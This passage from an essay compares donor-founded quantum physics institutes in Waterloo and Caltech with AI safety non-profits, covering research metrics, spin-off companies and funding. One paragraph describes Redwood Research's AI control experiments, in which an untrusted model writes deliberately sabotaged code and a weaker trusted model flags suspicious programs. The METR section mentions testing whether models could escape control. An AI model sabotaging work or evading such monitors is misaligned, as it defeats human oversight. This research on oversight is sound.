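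The fall from first to fourth is much weaker evidence, because the calculation removes Perimeter's papers without accounting for what their authors would have done otherwise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country publishes 10,000 physics papers, of which 220 are in the world's top 1%. One institute wrote 1,000 of the papers, including 50 of the 220. In the country's three closest rivals, 2.1%, 2.0% and 1.9% of physics papers are in the top 1%.

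| What the institute's researchers would have done without it | Country's papers | In the top 1% | Share | Rank | Excellent papers lost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written nothing | 9,000 | 170 | 1.89% | Fourth | 50 |
| Worked just as well at the country's universities | 10,000 | 220 | 2.20% | First | 0 |
| Worked just as well, half of them abroad | 9,500 | 195 | 2.05% | Second | 0 |
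| Stayed in the country, but written only 35 excellent papers | 10,000 | 205 | 2.05% | Second | 15 |

Deleting the papers means assuming the first row, which is the least believable because nearly everyone Perimeter wanted to hire could have found work as a physicist elsewhere. The third and fourth rows give the country the same rank, but the world loses 15 excellent papers in one of them and nothing in the other. A donor therefore can't use a national ranking to tell whether an institute improved anyone's research or only moved the researchers.

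Deletion has other problems. Many of Perimeter's associate faculty are also professors at Waterloo, so removing their papers also removes some of the university's work. And 2019 was unusual because the Event Horizon Telescope, a project involving more than 50 institutions, released its picture of a black hole that year. If the calculation removed every paper with a Perimeter author, it removed papers from that project too, although Perimeter had done only part of the work.

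### Why citations can't measure a field's speed

Even a perfect citation count would not show whether quantum information advanced sooner. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Who Are Canada's Research Powerhouses?* calls a country's share of top-cited papers "a zero-sum game". If every physicist made discoveries twice as fast, 1% of papers would still be in the top 1%.

Total citations have the opposite weakness, because they can only go up. Henderson reports that Perimeter's papers had about 115,000 citations in 2016, ISED counted 290,000 by 2020, and COKI's *Perimeter Institute*, a page from a project that tracks open access publishing, gives 482,000 for work published up to 2025. The three sources may not count in the same way, but the total would have kept rising even if Perimeter had closed in 2020, since people go on citing old papers. IQC had a target of 35,000 citations by 2019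 and reached 47,564, but an institute is fairly sure to meet this kind of target eventually.

Citation databases also tend to undervalue young fields. The established ones index only journals selected for being the most cited in their subfields, as the Council of Canadian Academies' *Using Open Alex to Assess Canadian Research Outputs* (2025) explains. Work on new subjects often appears in less conventional venues. An evaluator who relied on leading physics journals in 1990 could easily have missed Bennett and Brassard's key distribution protocol.

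In a new field, talks at a selective conference are a better sign of quality than citations, because specialists choose them soon after the work is done. IQC's researchers gave more than 44 talks in five years at Quantum Information Processing, the field's main annual conference. ISED estimates that these made up 13% of the breakthrough research presented there. That is a large share for one institute, but it has the same limitation as the citation figures, because a good theorist at IQC would presumably have given good talks elsewhere.

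### Freedom to fail

Burton designed Perimeter on the assumption that scientists do better work if they don't have to keep justifying it. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested a similar idea by comparing biologists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports biologists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and reviews them leniently at the first renewal. The US National Institutes of Health mostly pays for defined projects and reviews them more often.

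Because the charity picks outstanding people, the three economists compared them not with ordinary grant holders but with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on government grants. They gave most weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the charity's investigators, then measured how each group's output changed. The charity's support seemed to raise the number of papers by 39% and to nearly double the number in the top 1% by citations. Its investigators also had more flops, as one would expect of people who take bigger risks.

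These figures mean that the share of papers in the top 1% rose by about two-fifths. If freedom raised Perimeter's share by the same proportion, that share would have been about 3.3% without it, instead of 4.7%. That is still well above the Canadian average, and careful hiring could explain the rest. But freedom may have had a smaller effect than the comparison suggests, because the charity also gives its investigators a lot of money, and its judges may spot promise that doesn't show in a list of publications. There is also no particular reason to expect the same effect in physics, and these were established biologists with their own laboratories, while most of Perimeter's researchers are postdocs.

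### Moving scientists into the same building

People who want to work together often arrange to be neighbours, so collaboration between neighbours is weak evidence that proximity causes it. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied a case where scientists had hardly any choice of neighbours. The Jussieu campus in Paris was full of asbestos, which the French government banned from public buildings in 1996. A separate agency then moved the laboratories around the campus in five waves over 17 years, often with short notice and little say in where they went.

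Catalini used 39,527 papers to follow collaboration among 328 laboratories. During the moves, 383 pairs of laboratories that had been in different buildings ended up in the same one, and 248 pairs that had shared a building were separated. He compared how each pair's collaboration changed after the move with the change over the same years among pairs that had not moved together. This rules out a permanent interest in each other's work as the explanation for any change.

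At Jussieu, sharing a building made a pair of research groups about 3.5 times as likely to write a paper together. Collaboration was rare to begin with, at only 0.4% of pairs in an average year. At those rates, an institute with 20 groups, and so 190 possible pairs, would average about one collaborating pair a year if the groups were scattered and nearly three if they shared a building.

Three of his other results bear on quantum institutes:

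- The effect came mostly from laboratories that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, for example because they worked on different topics and read different journals. Physicists and computer scientists in the 1990s were in just that position.
- Moving laboratories apart again did not significantly reduce their collaboration, although their research topics drifted apart. This is encouraging for the Caltech model, in which postdocs spend a few years along the same corridor and then leave.
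- When neighbours did collaborate, their joint work was 1.36 times as likely to reach the top quarter by citations. They probably also attempted more weak projects, because trying an idea with someone next door costs so little.

Across the campus as a whole, laboratories collaborated less during the moves and did more work on their own, perhaps because the agency had given them neighbours they would not have chosen. A founder can choose, and Preskill thought carefully about whom to mix. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a new building to produce collaboration by itself.

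Colleagues also matter. *Peer Effects in Academic Research* uses a French national contest that decides where researchers work, and finds that they benefit from good colleagues, even those they never write a paper with. The benefit appears only for particular combinations of specialism, age and gender. Men gained a lot from having other men as colleagues, while the effects for every other combination were about half as large. An institute that hires brilliant people may therefore help some of its members less than others.

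### Grants for whole centres

The closest thing to a trial of research centres also comes from France. The government's Laboratoires d'Excellence (LabEx) scheme gave €1.5 billion to 170 groups of researchers, each based in one area and working on a common theme. Expert reviewers graded the proposals, so economists could compare the winners with groups that had received similar grades but no money. Nobody seems to have made this kind of comparison for the quantum institutes' postdocs.

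Carayol and Henry, in *Programme Laboratoires d’Excellence*, found that the funding completely changed who worked with whom. Members wrote many more papers with others in their own centre, but their productivity rose only slightly. Counts of joint papers, which both Canadian evaluations of IQC used, will therefore make a centre look more effective than it is.

Carayol, Henry and Lanoe (2020) found in *Stimulating Peer Effects?* that the leading experts on a centre's theme, whose work the proposal had cited, gained less than people on the edge of that theme. Those on the edge formed new links with the experts and published more in total. This is a good argument for IQC's habit of drawing in chemists, engineers and mathematicians from ordinary departments, but a weaker one for an institute that recruits people already famous in the subject.

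The LabEx results probably understate how much an institute could help a field with no established jobs, because the French researchers whose proposals failed still had jobs in the same subjects. But LabEx covered many established subjects and was large enough to include failures, while the quantum institutes that people write about are the ones that did well.

### Did the institutes create work or move it?

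IQC's interviewees told Industry Canada that the institute's equipment had attracted leading researchers and students "who would have gone elsewhere". The evaluators treated this as an achievement, and it was one for Canada. But it helped the field as a whole only if those people did better work in Waterloo than they would have done elsewhere.

Hardy and Spekkens are Perimeter's two best-known appointments in quantum foundations. Hardy would very likely have continued the same research at Oxford, but without Perimeter, Spekkens might have had to leave the subject. Judging Perimeter by its publications gives it equal credit for Hardy's work, which it moved, and Spekkens's, which might not otherwise have been done.

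The best evidence on what happens when a university loses people comes from the Nazi period. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and the Allies later bombed many of the buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, and the bomb damage was just as uneven. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980.

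Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was still visible decades later. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from one another. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Losing outstanding scientists reduced output the most.

Waldinger's study supports spending on people before buildings, as IQI did. Applying this to experiments would be rash, because building a quantum processor requires laboratories like IQC's, which contain much more equipment than a physicist needed in 1935. A more important limitation here is that Waldinger measured what departments lost, and many of the dismissed scientists carried on working in Britain and the United States, including some from Göttingen who went to Princeton. The results show that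 a few excellent appointments can improve a department for decades, as Waterloo hoped, but they don't show that the world gets more physics when such people move.

### Would the discoveries have come later?

Some more invented numbers illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that progress is proportional to the number of people working on a subject, and that 50 of a field's 1,000 researchers are at an institute. If all 50 would otherwise have left the subject, ten years of progress would have taken about ten and a half years. If 40 of them would have found another job in the subject, the delay is only about five weeks. But in a field of 100 people, with 20 at the institute and half of those likely to leave without it, the delay is more than a year.

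Progress isn't proportional to headcount, because one researcher like Kitaev can matter more than 50 average ones. But the calculation does show why an institute's founding date matters so much. IQI and Perimeter began when the field was small and offered few jobs, so they could plausibly have brought some theoretical results forward by a year or more. An institute of the same size founded in 2020 would need to do something companies and universities were not already doing.

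The evidence now available can't settle whether dedicated institutes speed up a field, but several kinds of data would help. One is a record of near-simultaneous discoveries. The five-qubit code and the general theory of quantum codes, for example, were each discovered twice, independently. When two groups reach the same result within a few months, losing either group would have delayed it by only those few months. An evaluator could take an institute's 50 most important results and search for independent versions that appeared within, say, two years. Results with no independent version would be the best candidates for discoveries that the institute sped up. The search would miss some rivals, because researchers often abandon work without publishing it when they learn that someone has beaten them. The evaluator would therefore also have to ask the leading people in the field what they had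 been working on.

Another approach is to compare subjects instead of people. Perimeter hired heavily in quantum foundations and hardly at all in many other small branches of theory. If independent experts listed the main open problems in several such branches in 2000, and others later recorded when somebody solved them, the records might show a difference in speed. The comparison would be imperfect because Burton chose subjects that good judges had told him were promising.

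Evaluators could also check whether the institutions that researchers left had replaced them. If Oxford hired somebody equally good in foundations after Hardy left, the field gained a researcher even though Hardy himself had only moved, but it gained much less if Oxford gave the post to another subject. None of the Canadian evaluators checked this, though it would have taken only a few phone calls per appointment.

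Finally, they could have compared costs. Perimeter had received C$496.2 million by 2016, including money for its building, according to Henderson, who also notes that most of it had not been through the scientific peer review that other publicly funded organisations go through. The same sum would have paid for a great many ordinary grants and postdocs in Canadian physics departments. Perimeter could have sped up its subjects and still been a poor use of the money, or it could have had a small effect that no other spending would have matched.

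A donor who founds an institute now could keep the shortlists for every post, ask each recruit what they would have done otherwise, and have outside experts write down which problems they expect the field to solve and by when. Most of this information is easy to collect at the time but almost impossible to reconstruct 20 years later.

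## Whether donor-built science becomes an industry: Waterloo's Quantum Valley

By 2013 Mike Lazaridis expected Waterloo's physicists to make discoveries and also to give the region an industry, as transistor research had done for California.

Lazaridis's model was Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Quantum Valley Investments' *The Analogy* gives his version of the story. In 1909 the head of AT&T wanted a telephone line from New York to San Francisco in time for a 1915 world's fair. Researchers told him it was impossible, so the company recruited the best young scientists it could find, and their work on the vacuum tube made the line possible. Bell Labs later invented the transistor. In 1955 William Shockley, one of the inventors, left to start a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. It failed, but his employees later founded Intel and other firms, and Silicon Valley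 grew up around them. Lazaridis thought Waterloo could follow the same path, with theory at Perimeter, experiments at IQC and then private capital to turn the results into companies. He called the future industry "Quantum Valley".

One problem with the analogy is that Bell Labs was in New Jersey, while the industry grew up on the other side of the country, where one of the lab's scientists had moved. This is decent evidence that basic research can lead to an industry, but it gives little reason to expect the industry to develop nearby. AT&T also needed better telephone equipment and could use what its scientists invented, whereas Perimeter and IQC had no parent company to buy what they produced.

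It's also doubtful that Lazaridis planned all three steps from the start, and the plan probably took shape after the first two. Quantum Valley Investments writes that in 2000 he already meant the research to lead to commercial technologies. But in MIT Technology Review's *The Bell Labs of Quantum Computing* (2013), he described his earlier giving as "very altruistic, very much philanthropy", and said researchers had then come to him with ideas for spin-offs. In another interview that year, which Perimeter Institute republished, he recalled having a sort of epiphany during a recent visit to an IQC laboratory.

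### A fund and a laboratory

Lazaridis and Doug Fregin launched Quantum Valley Investments in March 2013 with C$100 million of their own money. Research Money's *Lazaridis and Fregin launch $100M quantum VC fund* (2013) reported that they were also looking for other investors, but the firm's timeline describes the fund as entirely theirs. The firm offers researchers capital and business advice and aims to keep their discoveries in Canada.

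Lazaridis had stepped down as co-chief executive of BlackBerry the year before, and the company's falling share price had cut his paper wealth by more than US$2 billion. The institutes couldn't assume he would always be able to give as much. Waterloo's quantum industry then consisted of products like a US$13,000 device for measuring entangled photons, sold by Raymond Laflamme's own small company. Laflamme told MIT Technology Review that when people asked him in 2001 about spin-offs, he used to say they would take 20 years, which he thought was a safe answer.

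Because Lazaridis and Fregin used their own money, they could wait as long as they liked for returns. Venture capital funds usually have to pay back their investors after about ten years, which is too soon for much of quantum technology.

They also paid for laboratories. By 2014, according to Quantum Valley Investments, the firm was building four, shielded from vibration and magnetic fields, at a cost of over C$5.5 million. A separate body, the Quantum Valley Ideas Lab, later took on applied research that was too practical for a university group and too early for a company. Its work includes quantum sensors, and in 2021 it won money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, according to a headline in Research Money's *Mentions*.

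### Start-ups, patents and graduates

ISED counted 3 start-ups from IQC in 2014–15 and 14 in 2019–20. By the end of that period, IQC's faculty held 47 patents and had applied for another 94. The share of IQC's graduates who worked in industry rose from 16% to 33%.

These figures are weak evidence of an industry in Waterloo. A start-up can consist of a professor and a website, and an invention can be patented even if nobody wants to buy it. The graduates in industry include any who took jobs at Google in California. Companies worldwide were also hiring more quantum physicists in those years, so the share of graduates in industry would probably have risen without any fund.

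A better measure is what the companies sell and how many people they employ. ISED's evaluators found that IQC's start-ups had three products on the market, and cited a forecast that Canada's quantum industry would employ about 16,000 people by 2030.

### Four companies

Quantum Benchmark sold software for finding out how often a quantum computer makes mistakes. Its founder, the IQC professor Joseph Emerson, had done pioneering work on a method called randomised benchmarking. The experimenter starts with a qubit at 0, applies $m$ randomly chosen operations and then one more that should undo them all, and checks whether the qubit is back at 0. Over many such sequences, the success rate is roughly

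$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}p^m,$$

where $p$ is slightly less than 1 and the average error per operation is $(1-p)/2$. If $p$ is 0.998, each operation has an error of one in 1,000, and the success rate falls to about 91% after 100 operations and 68% after 500. An unreliable detector changes the two halves in the formula but leaves $p$ alone. The experimenter can therefore measure very small errors with a detector that makes much larger ones.

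IQC's researchers later developed a version for larger machines, and ISED reported that Google and IBM were using their software. In May 2021 Keysight, an American maker of test equipment, bought the company. Keysight (2021) named two venture capital firms, VanEdge Capital and Quantonation, as the company's backers, but not the Lazaridis fund. University of Waterloo's *Quantum startup founded by Applied Mathematics professors acquired by major technology company* (2021) explains that the university's policy gives ownership of an invention to its inventor, so the university had no automatic claim to this one. Emerson remained a professor at Waterloo and became Keysight's head of quantum strategy.

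High Q Technologies fits Lazaridis's sequence best. It makes an instrument for studying the shapes of proteins, which matter in designing drugs. A biologist attaches two chemical tags to a protein, each with an unpaired electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. The instrument uses microwaves to measure how strongly the two magnets affect each other. Because this effect weakens with the cube of the distance between the tags, the biologist can use it to calculate distances of a few nanometres. High Q detects the faint signal with a superconducting sensor that Troy Borneman helped to develop as a postdoc at IQC, according to the Canada Foundation for Innovation.

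High Q Technologies has had money from the Lazaridis fund and the federal government. Communitech's *Work In Tech* dates its founding to 2013, though ISED gives 2018 as the launch. In January 2025 the company announced its first commercial sale, to researchers led by a professor at Saint Louis University, with delivery promised for later that year (High Q Technologies, 2025). By June 2026 it had a partnership with Creative Biostructure, which does laboratory work for drug developers. Even counting from 2018, High Q took about seven years to make a sale, which is a good argument for an owner who can wait. Its product is a long way from the quantum computer that Lazaridis called the holy grail, but it's a real instrument that came out of publicly funded physics.

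The other two companies can do business before anyone builds a useful quantum computer, because they help customers prepare for one. ISARA's software shows an organisation which encryption its networks use, so it can replace any that a quantum computer might break. ISARA's founders, Scott Totzke and Mike Brown, had led BlackBerry's security work for more than a decade, and in 2021 they had offices in the Quantum Valley Investments building, according to Communitech's *Hard problem, huge market* (2021). ISARA probably owes at least as much to BlackBerry as to IQC. It is still in business and still small, with 10 to 49 employees when it won a security award in 2026.

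evolutionQ has closer links with the institute, since its founders include Michele Mosca and Norbert Lütkenhaus. It raised about C$7 million in a round led by Quantonation, which is based in Paris, according to BetaKit's *University of Waterloo quantum expert-led EvolutionQ aims to help orgs*. In 2026 the World Economic Forum listed its headquarters as Waterloo and mentioned a separate company in Aachen, Germany.

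Three of the four companies were still based in Waterloo in 2026, and the fourth had been bought, which is a respectable survival rate. But ISARA and High Q together employ fewer than 100 people, and there are no public sales figures to show that any of the four has become a large business.

### The companies the government chose

In December 2025 the federal government signed agreements worth up to C$23 million each with four companies that are trying to build large, error-corrected quantum computers: Anyon Systems, Nord Quantique, Photonic and Xanadu (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon announces major new quantum initiative*, 2025). None is in Waterloo; they are based in Montreal, Sherbrooke, Coquitlam and Toronto, respectively.

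The programme was a response to a DARPA scheme that had advanced three of the four companies to its second round and could pay each of them up to US$316 million, according to The Logic. Canadian ministers evidently worried that the companies would move to the United States for the money. Companies in the Canadian programme must keep their headquarters in Canada, a condition introduced too late to affect Quantum Benchmark.

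Xanadu has done best. It trades on the Toronto and Nasdaq stock exchanges, and in August 2026 the government committed C$195 million to its new factory in a former Campbell's soup plant. *From soup to qubits* (Nichols, 2026) calls this Canada's largest investment in quantum manufacturing. Waterloo's companies have received much less.

| Company | City | Product | Recent federal support | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
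| Xanadu | Toronto | Quantum computers that use light | C$195 million, and up to C$23 million from the 2025 programme | 275 planned at the new factory |
| High Q | Waterloo | Instruments for protein research | C$6.5 million and C$3.7 million | 11 to 50 |
| ISARA | Waterloo | Software for managing encryption | C$1.75 million | 10 to 49 |
| QuantumCore | Waterloo | Amplifiers for quantum computers | C$1.7 million research grant | Five technical staff |

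The newest company is QuantumCore, co-founded by IQC professor Christopher Wilson. It listed on the Canadian Securities Exchange in April 2026, six months after its launch. The University of Waterloo's *Engineering prof's quantum startup raises $10.7 million* (2026) reports that private investors provided C$9 million of that sum. The company tests its amplifiers partly in the university's fabrication facility, which a start-up could hardly afford to build.

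Xanadu has some connection to Waterloo's institutes, but most of the science it relies on came from elsewhere. A tenth of the Perimeter faculty who answered ISED's survey, or about three people, said their research had led to involvement with start-ups, and Xanadu was one of those they named. Laflamme helped to show how photons could compute while he was still at Los Alamos. Xanadu also relies on an error-correcting code for light that Daniel Gottesman, Alexei Kitaev and John Preskill published in 2001, when Preskill's institute at Caltech had just started and Gottesman had not yet joined Perimeter. Christian Weedbrook, Xanadu's founder, told BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026) that decades of university research had helped Canada attract quantum scientists, which credits the country's universities as a whole rather than Waterloo in particular.

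Nord Quantique's chief technology officer, Marc-Antoine Lemonde, took his doctorate at McGill University in Montreal and held postdocs in Austria and Singapore. He told Reevely (2026), in *Quantum startups are shrinking the gap*, that as a student he had "no option" of working for a technology company. A former student of his lured him back to Quebec. Austria and Singapore therefore helped pay to train a Canadian company's chief technology officer, just as Canada has trained people for Google.

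Xanadu would probably exist without Perimeter and IQC. But choosing companies that build whole computers was bound to favour other cities, because Waterloo's companies mostly make instruments, software and parts. da Mota (2026), in *Canada makes moves to seize our quantum advantage*, argues that Canada should also try to control more of the supply chain, and QuantumCore would fit that strategy well. Xanadu is not yet proof of an industry either, because Weedbrook expects significant revenue only when the company has a large machine, in 2029 or 2030.

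### Did the patient gift pay off?

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, recommended Quantum Valley as a model for states such as New Jersey and Indiana that want to build the next high-tech industry. Admirers can point to Laflamme's forecast of 20 years, since Keysight bought Quantum Benchmark almost exactly 20 years after he made it. Anyone who had judged IQC by its companies in 2010 would have closed it too early.

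So far, however, the gift has been an expensive way to create jobs, and most of its return has been in physics. Lazaridis and his family have given more than C$290 million to Perimeter and the University of Waterloo, by his own firm's count, and governments have added hundreds of millions more. The resulting companies are small, and other Canadian cities have produced larger ones without a donor on his scale. Sherbrooke and the University of British Columbia did have public help, sharing about C$100 million from the federal fund that gave Waterloo C$76.3 million.

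### Did companies drain the institutes?

Critics of commercial work in universities worry that it takes professors away from open research and makes them secretive. Waterloo's professors have many outside roles. Emerson, Mosca, Lütkenhaus and Wilson have all founded companies, and David Cory, another IQC professor, sits on High Q's board. Commercial ties aren't limited to places with a donor, since Caltech's professors run Amazon's centre on its campus and Delft has corporate partners.

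An apparent fall in the number of papers IQC publishes could support the critics. IQC published about 180 papers in 2012, but ISED gives an average of 146 a year from 2013–14 to 2019–20. Meanwhile, the start-ups multiplied, and the number of professors grew from 23 to 32 between 2014–15 and 2019–20. This is weak evidence, because the two evaluations may have counted papers differently, and ten new experimenters spent part of the period setting up laboratories.

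ISED's survey of IQC's faculty is more reassuring, because professors who wanted to stay out of business evidently could. Of the 28 who replied, 43% were not pursuing commercial opportunities, some because their work was too theoretical or too far from a product, and others because a company would take too much time. The survey did not measure whether professors with companies published later or shared less, which is the critics' main concern.

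### The donor as investor

Lazaridis's position was unusual even by these standards, because he chaired Perimeter's board, had paid for much of IQC, and now owned a fund that could profit from the two institutes' research. Neil Turok and Laflamme, who ran the institutes, agreed to sit on the fund's scientific advisory board. Turok's job depended on the board that Lazaridis chaired. The fund's building also housed an advanced materials laboratory that belonged to IQC.

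No public evidence shows that a director favoured research the fund could sell, or that young researchers found it hard to turn down offers from the institute's main donor, though the arrangement could have led to both. Perimeter went on hiring people in subjects with no commercial prospects, such as quantum gravity. The university's ownership policy also left inventors free to raise money from other investors, as Quantum Benchmark and evolutionQ both did, so the fund did not control access to capital.

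But outsiders would have struggled to detect a problem. When Lazaridis launched the fund, he said it had already invested in some companies but declined to name them. ISED's evaluators described the fund only as one of the services that helped researchers commercialise their work.

Public money creates similar conflicts, because in a small field the people best able to judge a company often have a stake in one. In the University of Waterloo's *Major funding for quantum tech companies spun out of Waterloo*, Lütkenhaus, as IQC's director, welcomed federal grants to Waterloo's quantum start-ups. The grants were part of a national strategy that IQC had advised on. He had also co-founded a quantum company, evolutionQ, though it was not among the recipients named.

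A donor who also wants to invest could easily remove much of the risk by publishing the fund's holdings, keeping the institutes' directors off the fund's advisory board, and leaving the institutes' boards before making the first investment.

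## How donors founded AI safety organisations

In 2000, the year Lazaridis announced his C$100 million for Perimeter, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for it. He was about 20 and had taught himself the subject. The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in AI safety. Donors have since founded many others, mostly small non-profits with enough money for a year or two.

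### An institute that changed its mind

MIRI's founders originally wanted to speed AI up. When MIRI became a charity, Yudkowsky announced that its long-term purpose was to build the first AI more intelligent than people, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He later decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless someone first solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. MIRI then began working on alignment, mainly with mathematics.

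The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had little money at first. In 2011 its staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that Yudkowsky earned about US$80,000 and a colleague US$36,000, and that some visiting fellows got only a room and meals. Larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, which makes grants mainly from the money of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It had given MIRI more than US$14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

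At about that time MIRI concluded that nobody would solve alignment before companies built superhuman AI. It now campaigns for the world to stop developing AI until someone solves alignment. Its staff promote a bestselling book, brief politicians and draft treaties. It expected to spend about US$7.1 million in 2025 (MIRI, 2025). Its first fundraiser in six years brought in US$3.4 million, a little over half of its target. Two donors then gave US$12.9 million in total, including US$10 million from Moskovitz, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

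A permanent endowment is more attractive when the founder can be fairly sure what the work should be. If the Atkinses had endowed the institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI, their money would now be funding a campaign to prevent it. Perimeter, by contrast, has kept roughly the subjects it started with.

### Berkeley's centre

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is the AI safety organisation most like a quantum institute. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, leads it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the university US$5,555,550 over five years to start CHAI, an amount very close to NSF's first grant to IQI. As at Caltech, the university already employed the professors. Russell's seven collaborators came from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan.

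One of CHAI's main subjects is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. If a driver takes a detour that adds ten minutes and saves a US$3 toll, a machine could infer that the driver values an hour at less than US$18. But perhaps the driver didn't know about the toll road. The machine therefore needs a theory of human mistakes as well as human wishes, and it would learn the wrong values if that theory were wrong.

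Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains the grant. The funder hoped it would give researchers curious about AI safety somewhere to learn about it, let those already working on it spend more time on it, and help make the subject a normal part of computer science by supporting a centre at a famous university. Russell had other grants but would not have announced a centre without a large new one. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the outcome of a pending NSF application.

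It renewed its support in 2021 with about US$12 million over five years, roughly doubling the annual amount, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. CHAI also received smaller sums through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate charity. One grant of US$705,000 helped the charity hire machine learning researchers who worked with the centre, and another, of US$500,000, paid for interns and their computing.

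### Two new non-profits and an exit grant

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, started in 2021 with four grants from Open Philanthropy worth US$9.42 million. The next grant, of US$10.7 million, covered only 18 months, and another US$5.3 million followed in 2023. None of this money paid for professorships, and no university backed Redwood.

Redwood's best-known work is on AI control, the study of how people could safely use a powerful model even if it might be trying to cause harm. In one set of experiments, GPT-4 played the untrustworthy model and wrote programs that might contain a deliberate flaw. A weaker model, which the researchers trusted, scored how suspicious each program was, and human experts checked the most suspicious ones. If one of 1,000 programs were sabotaged and the experts had time to check 20, they would find it 2% of the time by choosing at random. If the weaker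 model usually ranked it among the 20 most suspicious, they would usually find it.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco does research, trains people and campaigns. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* gives the first general grant as US$5.16 million, in November 2022. CAIS received another US$4 million the following April, and US$1.4 million for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of US$1.87 million, enough for about one more year (*Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*). CAIS found other donors, but with only eleven months between its first and last general grants from Open Philanthropy, it could hardly have offered anyone a ten-year job.

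### METR, which tests the companies' models

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It studies whether the most advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control. One of its methods is to time skilled people on a range of tasks and then give the same tasks to a model. A model might succeed at nearly everything that takes a person ten minutes and fail at nearly everything that takes ten hours. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which lets people compare models released years apart.

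METR received its first large award in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that works through TED, the conference organisation. The donors gave about US$38 million for joint work by METR and the RAND Corporation, of which about US$17 million went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be a large expense. It gets a little public money from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical help, and the British government's AI Security Institute is among its donors.

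### LawZero and the governments

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded, incubated it. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero had raised US$30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. A Gates Foundation grant soon took the total past US$35 million.

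LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. For example, it could estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. For this use, Scientist AI would have to model the world about as accurately as the agent does, so LawZero needs far more computing power than most non-profits.

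Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that by February 2026 LawZero planned to grow to more than 200 staff. In September the Canadian and German governments promised it C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" that amount, so the final sum may be smaller.

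LawZero (2025) said at its launch that being a non-profit would insulate it from "market and government pressures". If the two governments pay in full, more than four-fifths of what it has raised will be public money. It may well stay independent, but non-profit status alone won't guarantee that.

### Training people in weeks

Doctorates take years, so donors have also paid for short training programmes. The best known is MATS, which started in Berkeley in 2021 and pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about ten weeks. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, looked up the 292 people who had finished before that year and identified the current jobs of 242. About 80% were working on AI safety. Of these, 34% worked at non-profits, 27% at companies, 15% at universities and 6% in government, while 18% worked independently.

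Even if everyone he couldn't trace had left the subject, about two-thirds of the 292 would have stayed. This is impressive for such a short programme, but the selection effect is at least as serious as it was for IQI's postdocs, because people apply to MATS already wanting to work on AI safety, and it turns most of them away. Ten weeks can show someone what research is like and introduce them to employers, but it can't replace the years Verstraete and Spekkens spent working out ideas that others thought unpromising.

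### The two fields side by side

The estimates of AI safety funding in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to more than US$500 million in 2025 and about US$1.8 billion in 2026, though they are rough and may count some grants twice. Despite this growth, most AI safety organisations look quite unlike the quantum institutes. In the table, a permanent post is one that doesn't depend on the next grant.

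| Organisation | First large gift | Permanent posts | Graduate students | Building | Public money | Who sets the research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | C$120 million, pledged in 2000 | Long renewable contracts at first | 77 doctoral students in 2019–20 | Its own | Large grants | Researchers, within fields the founders chose |
| IQC | C$3 million in 2002, C$30.3 million in 2004 | University professorships | 203 in 2019–20 | Purpose-built, shared | Large grants | Professors |
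| IQI | About US$5 million over five years from 2000 | University professorships | Caltech's | Borrowed rooms | Most | Postdocs and professors |
| MIRI | Founders' money from 2000 | None | None | Offices | None known | Its leaders |
| CHAI | US$5.6 million over five years from 2016 | University professorships | Berkeley's | University offices | Little | Russell and other professors |
| Redwood | US$9.4 million in 2021 | None | None | Offices | None known | Its leaders |
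| CAIS | US$5.2 million in 2022 | None | None | Offices | None known | Its leaders |
| METR | About US$17 million in 2024 | None | None | Offices | Little | Its leaders |
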